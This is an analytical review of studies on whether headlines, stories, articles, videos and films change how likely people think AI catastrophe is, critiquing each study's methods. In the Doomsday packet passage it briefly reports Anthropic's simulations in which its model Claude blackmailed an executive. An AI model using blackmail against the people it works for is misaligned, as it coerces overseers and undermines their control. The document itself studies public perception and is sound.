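The closest thing to a test of such material is a small study in *Effective AI Outreach* by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Wilson divided 100 Americans into four groups of 25 and gave each group a different short text. One reported experts' concerns. Another explained how an AI that takes its goals literally could come to seek resources, as in the paperclip thought experiment, but didn't mention paperclips. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control to AI systems, similar to *AI 2027*.

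Participants spent an average of about three minutes on the text and questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that changing how people see these risks is highly tractable.

The study can't support that conclusion. It had no control group, since everyone read one of the four texts, and Wilson did not measure concern before and after. Instead, participants rated how much their own concern had changed, so they had to remember how concerned they had been a few minutes earlier and could easily tell what the question was for. The answer options were also lopsided, with three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", so someone answering at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern.

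Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had a personal reason to be encouraging. The other 80 were paid participants from the research platform Prolific.

Wilson also cites an effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. But in this analysis the figure measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had alarmed people equally, and it could be large if one had alarmed people and another had reassured them.

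Wilson assigned the texts at random, so their effects can be compared. Average concern was highest for the story, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and lowest for the text on literal goals, at 1.24. Nine of the 25 people who read the story were much more concerned, compared with two of the 25 who read the eight-year-old analogy. But the differences in the averages were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the plain summary of expert opinion came second, at 1.52. The story also began with real incidents, such as a Microsoft chatbot threatening a philosophy professor, so even a reliable advantage might have come from the information rather than the storytelling. Wilson asked about concern, so the results don't show whether anyone's p(doom) changed.

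### When a higher estimate is a correction

People tend to underestimate possibilities that no one has pointed out to them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a diagram without three of the main branches, including the ignition system. For them, "all other problems" included the missing branches, so they should have attributed about 47% of failures to it, but they attributed 14%.

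An AI thought experiment could supply a missing branch of this kind. Wilson describes friends who asked why a machine with no desires would turn against people, and says explaining how goals lead to sub-goals was often effective. Someone who puts the risk at 1% because she thinks only a malicious machine could be dangerous has made an error in reasoning. Once she sees the error through the paperclip maximiser, she should probably raise her estimate.

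Research on pandemics supports this defence. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that people's perception of risk improved when they imagined the consequences and also received facts. Researchers can compare beliefs about infection with data on cases, but they have no similar data for AI catastrophe, so they can't easily tell whether a reader whose estimate rises from 1% to 20% has become more accurate or has overshot.

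Experiments could test the effect of repetition as well as compare vivid and plain versions of the same argument. A reader who has understood from the paperclip maximiser that a machine can be dangerous without malice learns nothing more from a second story about a machine that makes staples. If the second story still raises her estimate of the risk, she isn't correcting the estimate in response to new information.

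## Experiments with headlines, articles and short stories

Several research teams have given volunteers texts about AI and then surveyed their views. The texts range from a single sentence to eight pages of news and research, and the volunteers include members of the public and AI experts. None of the teams asked volunteers for a percentage chance of catastrophe, so the results are only indirect evidence about p(doom).

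### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists, ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's present harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

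The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the first study, the average rating rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, as much as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. In the third study, of 4,800 Americans, it rose by 0.25 points. That study also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale. This increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

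These figures are hard to interpret because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. As with *AI 2027*, someone might find a catastrophe plausible without thinking it probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. That question is their closest measure of p(doom), but the main text of their article gives no estimate of how the catastrophe headlines affected the answers.

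People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as much more worried about present risks, but the questions were about what AI might do, not how people felt.

Participants also rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and they gave existential risks and present harms about the same score. This is strange if they were thinking of human extinction. They may have rated biased decisions and misinformation so highly that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher. Or they may not have really pictured extinction, in which case a more vivid text might have affected them more than five headlines did.

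### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Scientific American* has argued that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a similar editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Vividness may be part of the problem. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that thought experiments make AI catastrophe very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

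If the critics are right, people who have just read about catastrophe should rate present harms lower. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in several ways. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the p-value corrected for multiple tests, and values below 0.05 are statistically significant.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p |
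|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

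Six of the seven ratings went up. The seventh fell by more than any of the others rose, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. If it were real, it would mean that reading about catastrophe made people see bias and job losses as less serious. But it disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category.

The only significant change was an increase, so a warning about extinction may make AI seem slightly more dangerous in general. The theory of risk as feelings predicts this, because a reader in a worse mood should raise her estimates of other dangers too. But a reader who learns that experts consider AI powerful enough to end civilisation might also reasonably conclude that it could take her job.

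These results count against the idea that a person who hears about one danger stops caring about another. They are weaker evidence about institutions. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a minister with time for one bill or an editor with one front page has to choose. To test whether institutions neglect one danger when they attend to another, researchers would need to study budgets, legislation and news coverage, or at least make respondents choose.

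### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Tabi Ward and colleagues, comes closer to testing vividness than Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, which varied what the headlines were about. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions about the same risk, one following an individual victim and the other using statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

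Participants' self-reported concern about AI risks rose after reading either version, but Ward and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so a demand effect could explain the rise. The difference between the versions is better evidence. People who read about an individual ended up 0.06 points more concerned than people who read the statistics (p = 0.016). The post does not give the length of the scale, but on a five-point scale that would equal six more readers in every hundred moving up one step. The effect is therefore probably real but very small.

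Ward and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not, to test why the individual stories worked better. Participants' ratings of how vivid the story was accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero, and how controllable the risk seemed mattered very little. Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness fully explains the advantage of individual victims.

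That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The researchers did not control how vivid participants found a story, and a reader alarmed by a story may call it vivid for that reason. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) also warn that identifiable and statistical victims differ in several ways, any of which could explain why people respond to them differently. For example, a story about one person usually describes a harm that has definitely happened, whereas a statistic may describe only a chance of harm.

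The post is also inconsistent about which version was more vivid. The text says readers found the individual victims more vivid, but a chart caption says they found them less vivid. The mediation analysis supports the text. It gives the statistical version the higher code number and finds a negative effect through vividness, so the statistical version was less vivid, assuming that vividness increases concern. The caption also numbers the versions 0 and 1, while the analysis numbers them 1 and 2, so someone may have mixed up the labels. Ward and colleagues have put their data online, and the average vividness ratings there would show which statement is correct.

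Most of the stories came from news reports of harms that had already happened. The exception was a hypothetical story about a nerve agent that AI had designed, and the version with an individual victim was the most compelling of all the stories. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to describe future dangers, but it is only one story, and a nerve agent may be frightening regardless of who designs it.

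Ward and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is harder to present through one person, but still advise people who want to raise concern about such risks to make them vivid. They suggest that readers would find billions of AI workers easier to imagine as a danger than Yudkowsky's strawberry example, though they tested neither. One commenter on a copy of the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the finding applies to extinction and said that overly specific scenarios seem to backfire.

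### Alarming articles and human-like wording

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages to read, which takes much longer than the few seconds people spend on a headline. The researchers then asked nine comprehension questions and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right.

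In one group, 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the technology's dangers, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. The researchers included the packet mainly to check that one reading session could change people's views at all.

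On five-point scales, readers' opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for social impact and 37 for safety testing, both above the 10 they require for strong evidence. For fear of losing control of AI, it was 0.68, too close to 1 to favour either an effect or no effect.

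That last result is surprising, since much of the packet was about AI escaping human control. A change in the questions probably explains it. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. Participants first considered whether AI can influence people's opinions and whether humans may rely on it too much, and later whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Someone whose views had not changed would probably agree less with the later statements.

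The other four groups in the experiment provide a check on this. They read neutral explanations of either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each explanation had two versions, one that described the software in human terms and one that was plainer. The table shows the average changes for all five groups.

| What people read | Opinion of AI's social impact | Confidence in safety testing | Fear of losing control |
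|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |

Fear of losing control fell in every group, which could be because the later statements were harder to agree with, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers. All five groups had started within 0.06 points of one another, so the Doomsday packet probably made people more afraid of losing control than the neutral texts did, by between 0.15 and 0.61 points. Hou and colleagues do not report a statistical test for this comparison. The gap is smaller for the texts on language models, perhaps because one of those articles said that nobody fully understands how the models work,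 which is close to one of the later statements.

The neutral groups also strengthen the other two results. The researchers changed the questions about safety testing as well, but confidence rose in all four neutral groups and fell only among the Doomsday readers. They asked about social impact in the same words both times. On that question, the Doomsday readers happened to start with a more favourable opinion than any of the other four groups, so a little of their fall may be due to chance.

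Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to new information. Most people without a technical background have presumably never heard that a chatbot resorted to blackmail in a simulation, and learning this could fairly lower their opinion of AI. It is less clear how it should affect their view of safety testing. A reader might conclude that the models are unsafe, or that testing works, because the researchers found the problem before it hurt anyone.

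Human-like wording, the main subject of the experiment, made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two kinds of wording on 13 outcomes. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of them and was inconclusive for the other. They suggest that a text's content matters more than its style. This is only weak evidence about vividness, though, because replacing "the model processes the problem" with "the model thinks about the problem" doesn't give readers a scene to picture, and neither version described anything frightening.

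*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) tested vivid images more directly, in an experiment within a national online survey. Participants saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, personal robots or virtual assistants, or no picture. The pictures had no effect on whether they wanted to develop, fund or ban AI. Wording had a small effect. Among participants who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, 59% supported developing it, compared with 55% of those who read that it could spell the end of humanity. Film robots, like the images of terrorism in Bø and Wolff's experiment, may be too familiar for one more picture to matter.

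Longer texts seem to affect policy views more. Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles for their Doomsday packet partly because of an earlier experiment with more than 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one on its risks. The articles influenced readers' beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But the risks were mostly everyday ones, such as students no longer learning to write, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to warnings of catastrophe.

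### Readings for AI experts

Experts might be harder to influence because they have heard more of the arguments and can spot weak ones. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text.

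Each expert read one randomly assigned text out of four. The first was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The second was a summary of the main safety concerns by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The third was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, served as a baseline.

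The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario did no better than the baseline. They found Russell's text most convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Technically trained readers may take a gripping story as a sign that the evidence is weak, so vividness could be a disadvantage with them.

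Field interprets the lack of change in experts' views as a sign that they hold stable and coherent worldviews, but the survey was too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, a researcher would have a good chance of detecting a difference in effect between two texts only if it was roughly 0.85 standard deviations or larger. The 0.28-point increase that Hoes and Gilardi found would be about a quarter of a standard deviation on Field's scales. Even if experts responded as much as the public did, Field would probably have missed the effect.

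### Messages that make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in action rather than belief. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

Existential risk came last in this test, which means only that people preferred the other messages. One theme would have come last even if every message had made people more willing to sign a petition. The test had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody had to sign anything, so it does not show that warnings about extinction fail to motivate people or put them off. It also does not show that people disbelieve the warnings. A respondent could put the chance of extinction at 30% and still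 pick the message about children because they find it easier to imagine doing something about that problem.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although it is described in the paper's abstract as the weakest theme across all demographics. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the average. This happened to mental health, whose average would have been close to zero, or neutral, without a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

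That line was also an attempt at storytelling, so its failure is relevant to vividness. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible risks motivate people more than emotionally vivid stories that feel remote from their lives. This is compatible with Ward and colleagues' recommendation to use vivid stories, because most of Ward's stories were about recognisable present-day harms and so were also close to readers' lives. A message about extinction can be dramatic and still seem unrelated to the reader.

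The four people who ran the message test work in advocacy and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of Trippenbach and colleagues, they hope public concern about everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They take the danger seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the result supports a strategy Seismic had already proposed, and no independent team has repeated the test yet.

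### Results by outcome

Warnings of catastrophe changed people's views in some of these experiments but came last in another. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Stories about one victim raised concern slightly more than statistics (Ward and colleagues) | Mostly present harms |
| Probability | Headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Capability is not probability |
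| Policy | A sentence about the end of humanity led to slightly less support for AI than one about progress (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*) | No questions about specific safety laws |
| Willingness to act | People preferred messages about jobs and children to messages about extinction (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Measured preferences, not actions |

The Doomsday packet and Field's readings do not fit neatly into any row because the researchers asked about general beliefs, such as whether humans could lose control of AI or switch it off. Someone who no longer believes humans could switch AI off has a reason to raise her p(doom), but how far she would raise it is unknown.

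The evidence is weakest on whether vivid depictions change how probable people think an AI catastrophe is. An experiment could help test this by comparing vivid and plain versions of the same argument and asking readers for a percentage as well as a rating of worry. A reader who already chose the top of a five-point worry scale cannot go higher, even if the text raised her estimate from 40% to 90%.

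## Studies of films and video

If vivid scenes of catastrophe change how likely people think a catastrophe is, the effect should be easy to find among filmgoers. A feature film holds its audience for about two hours, far longer than a headline or an article, and uses actors, music and special effects. A popular one reaches millions of people. Most of the research concerns two films, one about nuclear war and one about climate change. Both are imperfect comparisons for AI because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and many people felt they had seen the climate change.

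### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Most of the main characters are dead or dying by the end. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, had said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how the public received the film.

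People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected a strong reaction. Nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties, while conservatives warned of mass hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility kept the next day free to help distressed viewers. The hotlines, however, received few calls. One operator near Washington said they had expected panic but got a thoughtful reaction. Overpeck notes that many news stories led with distraught viewers even when they described as many calm ones, which may partly explain the film's reputation.

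Polls from the time suggest that opinions barely changed. George Washington University found that support for the freeze movement was the same after the broadcast as before. *Time* magazine reported a poll in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war was unlikely. Support for a freeze had little room to grow, though, since some polls had already put it at eight in ten by 1982.

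Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects, partly because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and questioned the same people again afterwards. People's estimates of the probability of nuclear war and their feelings about it had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

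The lower estimates of survival may have been more accurate. One official in Reagan's Defense Department had claimed that people could survive by digging a ditch and covering it with doors and earth, and the film showed why that was unlikely to work. But the chance of surviving a war is different from the chance that a war happens. A film about AI could similarly convince viewers that a takeover would kill everyone without making them think one is more likely.

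Many of the changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the widely publicised controversy around it. Tension with the Soviet Union could also have contributed, and the first survey may have got people thinking about nuclear war. If the researchers had surveyed only viewers, they might have concluded that the film caused all of the changes.

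Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also make a film's influence look too small. If a broadcast starts a national debate, people who missed it still hear the debate from colleagues and on the news, which can change their beliefs too. Subtracting that change from the change among viewers removes part of the film's effect.

Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent a nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, he said publicly that it contained nothing people didn't already know. He continued to insist that the United States place new nuclear missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on missile defence. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Reagan seems to have taken his distress as a reason to pursue the policies he already favoured.

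A television news programme followed two politically active families, the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, and the Levys, who supported deterrence. The Bartons thought the film would wake up complacent people. The Levys thought it was propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. Both families agreed about the film's message, but it persuaded neither family to change sides.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

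In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which opened in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and a new ice age begins almost at once. Scientists were debating whether the current could shut down, but the filmmakers made up the speed of the freeze.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Of the 404 people who began, 301 completed both questionnaires, and the study had no comparison group. Only 5% of respondents had come because they were interested in films about climate change or the environment, while most had come because they liked the trailer. That makes them more like ordinary filmgoers than the audience at a talk about AI and extinction, who chose the event for its subject.

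Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most people (61%) gave the same rating both times, while 26% became more concerned and 12% less. Nearly all the ratings that changed did so by one point. Many people had started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to move up.

Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, but not significantly more concerned about terrorism, AIDS, poverty or genetically modified food. The film seems more likely to have made people think about the environment in general than to have only put them in a worse mood. A worse mood, the explanation suggested by one version of the theory of risk as feelings, should have raised concern about terrorism too.

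At the same time, viewers rated it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetime. The average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). Both changes were statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation for concern and an eighth for likelihood.

Lowe and colleagues summarise the second result as a fall in belief in extreme events, but they could not tell whether that belief had fallen, because they asked how likely the film's sudden change was only after people had seen it. The average answer was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale. The drop they did measure could also come from a change in how people understood the question. A viewer who took "climate change" to mean hotter summers before the film and New York under ice afterwards could give a lower number without changing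 her expectations about the weather.

American viewers seem to have reacted differently. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies how people perceive climate change, ran a national survey a week before the film's release and another four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film. In an essay also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age.

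People who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film. Leiserowitz found that the differences between viewers and non-viewers remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors, but two people with the same age, income and politics can still differ in how much they care about the climate. He concludes that films can have social impact "at scale. Period." That is too confident for a comparison between people who chose to see a film and people who did not.

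PIPA's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004), a poll of 753 Americans in the same month, found instead that watching the film did not significantly affect attitudes. But this is weak evidence against Leiserowitz. He estimates that about a tenth of Americans saw the film, so the poll would have included only about 75 viewers. With so few, PIPA would have had only about an even chance of detecting an 11-point gap like the one he found. PIPA also focused mostly on support for policies, which could stay the same while concern rises.

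| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | Same 301 people before and after | Concern up slightly, expectation of climate change in own lifetime down slightly |
| Leiserowitz | Viewers and non-viewers | Viewers more concerned and more likely to believe an ice age could happen |
| PIPA | Viewers and non-viewers among 753 people | No significant difference in attitudes |

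The British and American results on likelihood may both be right, because the studies asked different questions. Leiserowitz asked whether it was possible for warming to cause an ice age, while Lowe and colleagues asked people what they expected to live through. A viewer might learn from the film that an ocean current can shut down, but find the rest so absurd that she feels safer. Similarly, a film about AI could persuade people that a takeover is possible while lowering their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

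### Why viewers may discount spectacle

A month after the Norwich screenings, Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups with 11 of the viewers. Most did not believe the events in the film could happen. One kept returning to the idea that the world could freeze in a day, which made the rest of the film unbelievable to him. Another expected gradual changes instead of an apocalypse.

Several viewers had trouble telling which parts were true. One said the film would have had more impact if he had known where the science stopped and Hollywood began. A viewer who can't easily separate the real science about the ocean current from the invented instant freeze may discount both. Many films about AI have the same problem because they also mix real research with invention.

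Viewers also judged the film by who had made it, and some said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. Others felt distant from the events, which mostly took place in America. One viewer compared the film to *28 Days Later*, a horror film that had left him wondering for about a month how he would protect his family from zombies. He had evidently pictured the danger in detail but presumably never thought it was likely, which suggests that being able to imagine an event easily is not enough to make people think it more probable.

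Experiments with written stories support the same conclusion. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes research in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They used some of it even when the story was set in a fantasy world, though less than when the setting was ordinary.

Another possible explanation is contrast. Someone who has just watched a wave sweep through Manhattan in *The Day After Tomorrow* may find real climate forecasts mild. Similarly, a film in which an AI kills everyone in an afternoon could make a loss of control over several decades seem less worrying, even to a viewer who would otherwise have found the slow version plausible. None of the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* tested this. A researcher could do so by showing people either a sudden or a gradual catastrophe and then asking everyone about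 the gradual one.

Viewers probably discount what they see in documentaries less than what they see in fiction, since they do not expect documentaries to invent things. But documentary makers can still select and exaggerate, and viewers have less reason to be on guard.

### Films about robots

Studies of robot films are closer to the subject of AI, but they measured attitudes to machines and not the probability of a catastrophe.

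In the best-controlled of these studies, Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who meet the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

Those who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people. They scored a point higher than the other group on a five-point scale right after the film, and the gap was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot at either time. With so few students, the researchers could have missed a moderate change in willingness.

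Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own lives and principles, and those students were more willing to use one. This doesn't establish that the film made anyone more willing, because the researchers controlled which film people saw but not how they felt about robots. Someone who already likes the idea of a robot carer may say yes to all of these questions.

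The effect on clarity is more convincing, though some of it is simply learning from the film. One item asked whether students could name several chores a robot could do for an elderly person, and *Robot and Frank* shows a robot doing chores. Still, the effect suggests that a film can help people picture something they couldn't picture before, and that the picture lasts at least two weeks. If the theory of availability is right, a clear picture of an AI takeover should make a takeover seem more likely. Appel and colleagues did not test that, and they caution that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect than one about a friendly robot.

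In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. They recruited 132 at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes to robots and, for example, felt less uncomfortable about interacting with them. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

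In a study by Riek and colleagues, neither *The Terminator* nor *2001: A Space Odyssey* was associated with worse attitudes toward robots, though someone would expect that if frightening robot films made people fear robots. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were associated with slightly better attitudes. But as Riek and colleagues acknowledge, people who enjoy science fiction probably liked technology to begin with. The study can't show how watching *The Terminator* would affect someone who dislikes robots.

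The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether people oppose weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of exploiting science fiction to scare people. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority, Young and Carpenter varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked half the participants about science fiction films before the questions on weapons and the other half afterwards.

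Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on participants as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Who answered those questions first was random, so the added opposition is better evidence that films influence opinion than the correlation alone. However, this result comes from a small group of devoted fans, which makes it more likely to be a fluke than a result from a larger group. Researchers also disagree about how much a survey's context affects opposition to these weapons.

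Riek and colleagues found that heavy viewers were warmer towards robots, while Young and Carpenter found that they were more hostile to robotic weapons. These findings are compatible, because someone can like robots and still oppose arming them. A general scale of attitudes to robots may therefore be a poor guide to what people think about dangerous AI.

### Videos and articles about extinction

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory. Georgiadis surveyed ten groups of 50 people, all American or Dutch, and each group watched one video or read one article about the dangers of AI. Before and after, participants estimated the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers who studied robot films did not ask for a percentage. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to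 20.3%.

This is a large change for something that takes a few minutes, but the study had no comparison group, and asking people the same question twice can lead them to give the answer they think the researchers want. In a comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's post, Peter Wildeford also pointed out that people on Prolific, which supplied the participants, are more liberal and educated than average, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

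Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference. If each survey is weighted equally, that implies a rise of about ten points for videos and five for articles. The videos and articles differed in much more than format, so this result does not by itself show that video is more persuasive than print.

The study included three videos: a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings titled "I Tried To Warn You", a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's fears. Three of the seven articles were from Dutch newspapers, and the headline of one said that the government's digital agenda deserved more ambition. An article like that would probably raise fewer estimates than the Musk video, even if it were also presented as a video. The Dutch participants presumably read the Dutch articles, so nationality may also explain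 part of the gap.

The study also used only three videos, so one unusually persuasive video could produce the whole difference. The significance test accounts for variation among participants but not among videos. The CNN segment seems to have done best, and readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had done nothing special, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very well. Barrat's skill as a speaker would not carry over to other videos, and it is not evidence about AI.

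Some of the videos were not vivid. A detailed article about the end of the world can be more vivid than a filmed interview. A proper test of format would give people the same words as a transcript, a recording and a film with dramatic images.

A follow-up in April 2023 makes the advantage of video look less certain. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed seven more groups of 50 Americans and added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. The table lists the average changes, some of which are approximate.

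| What people saw or read | Rise in extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in concern (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* essay by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC on Gary Marcus's call for a pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN on Stuart Russell's call for a pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* essay by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
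| Fox News article on an AI "godfather" | 4 | 0.9 |

The largest rise in probability estimates came from a written essay in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. The Fox News video raised the average estimate about twice as much as the Fox News article, but it raised concern slightly less. Each group had only 50 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

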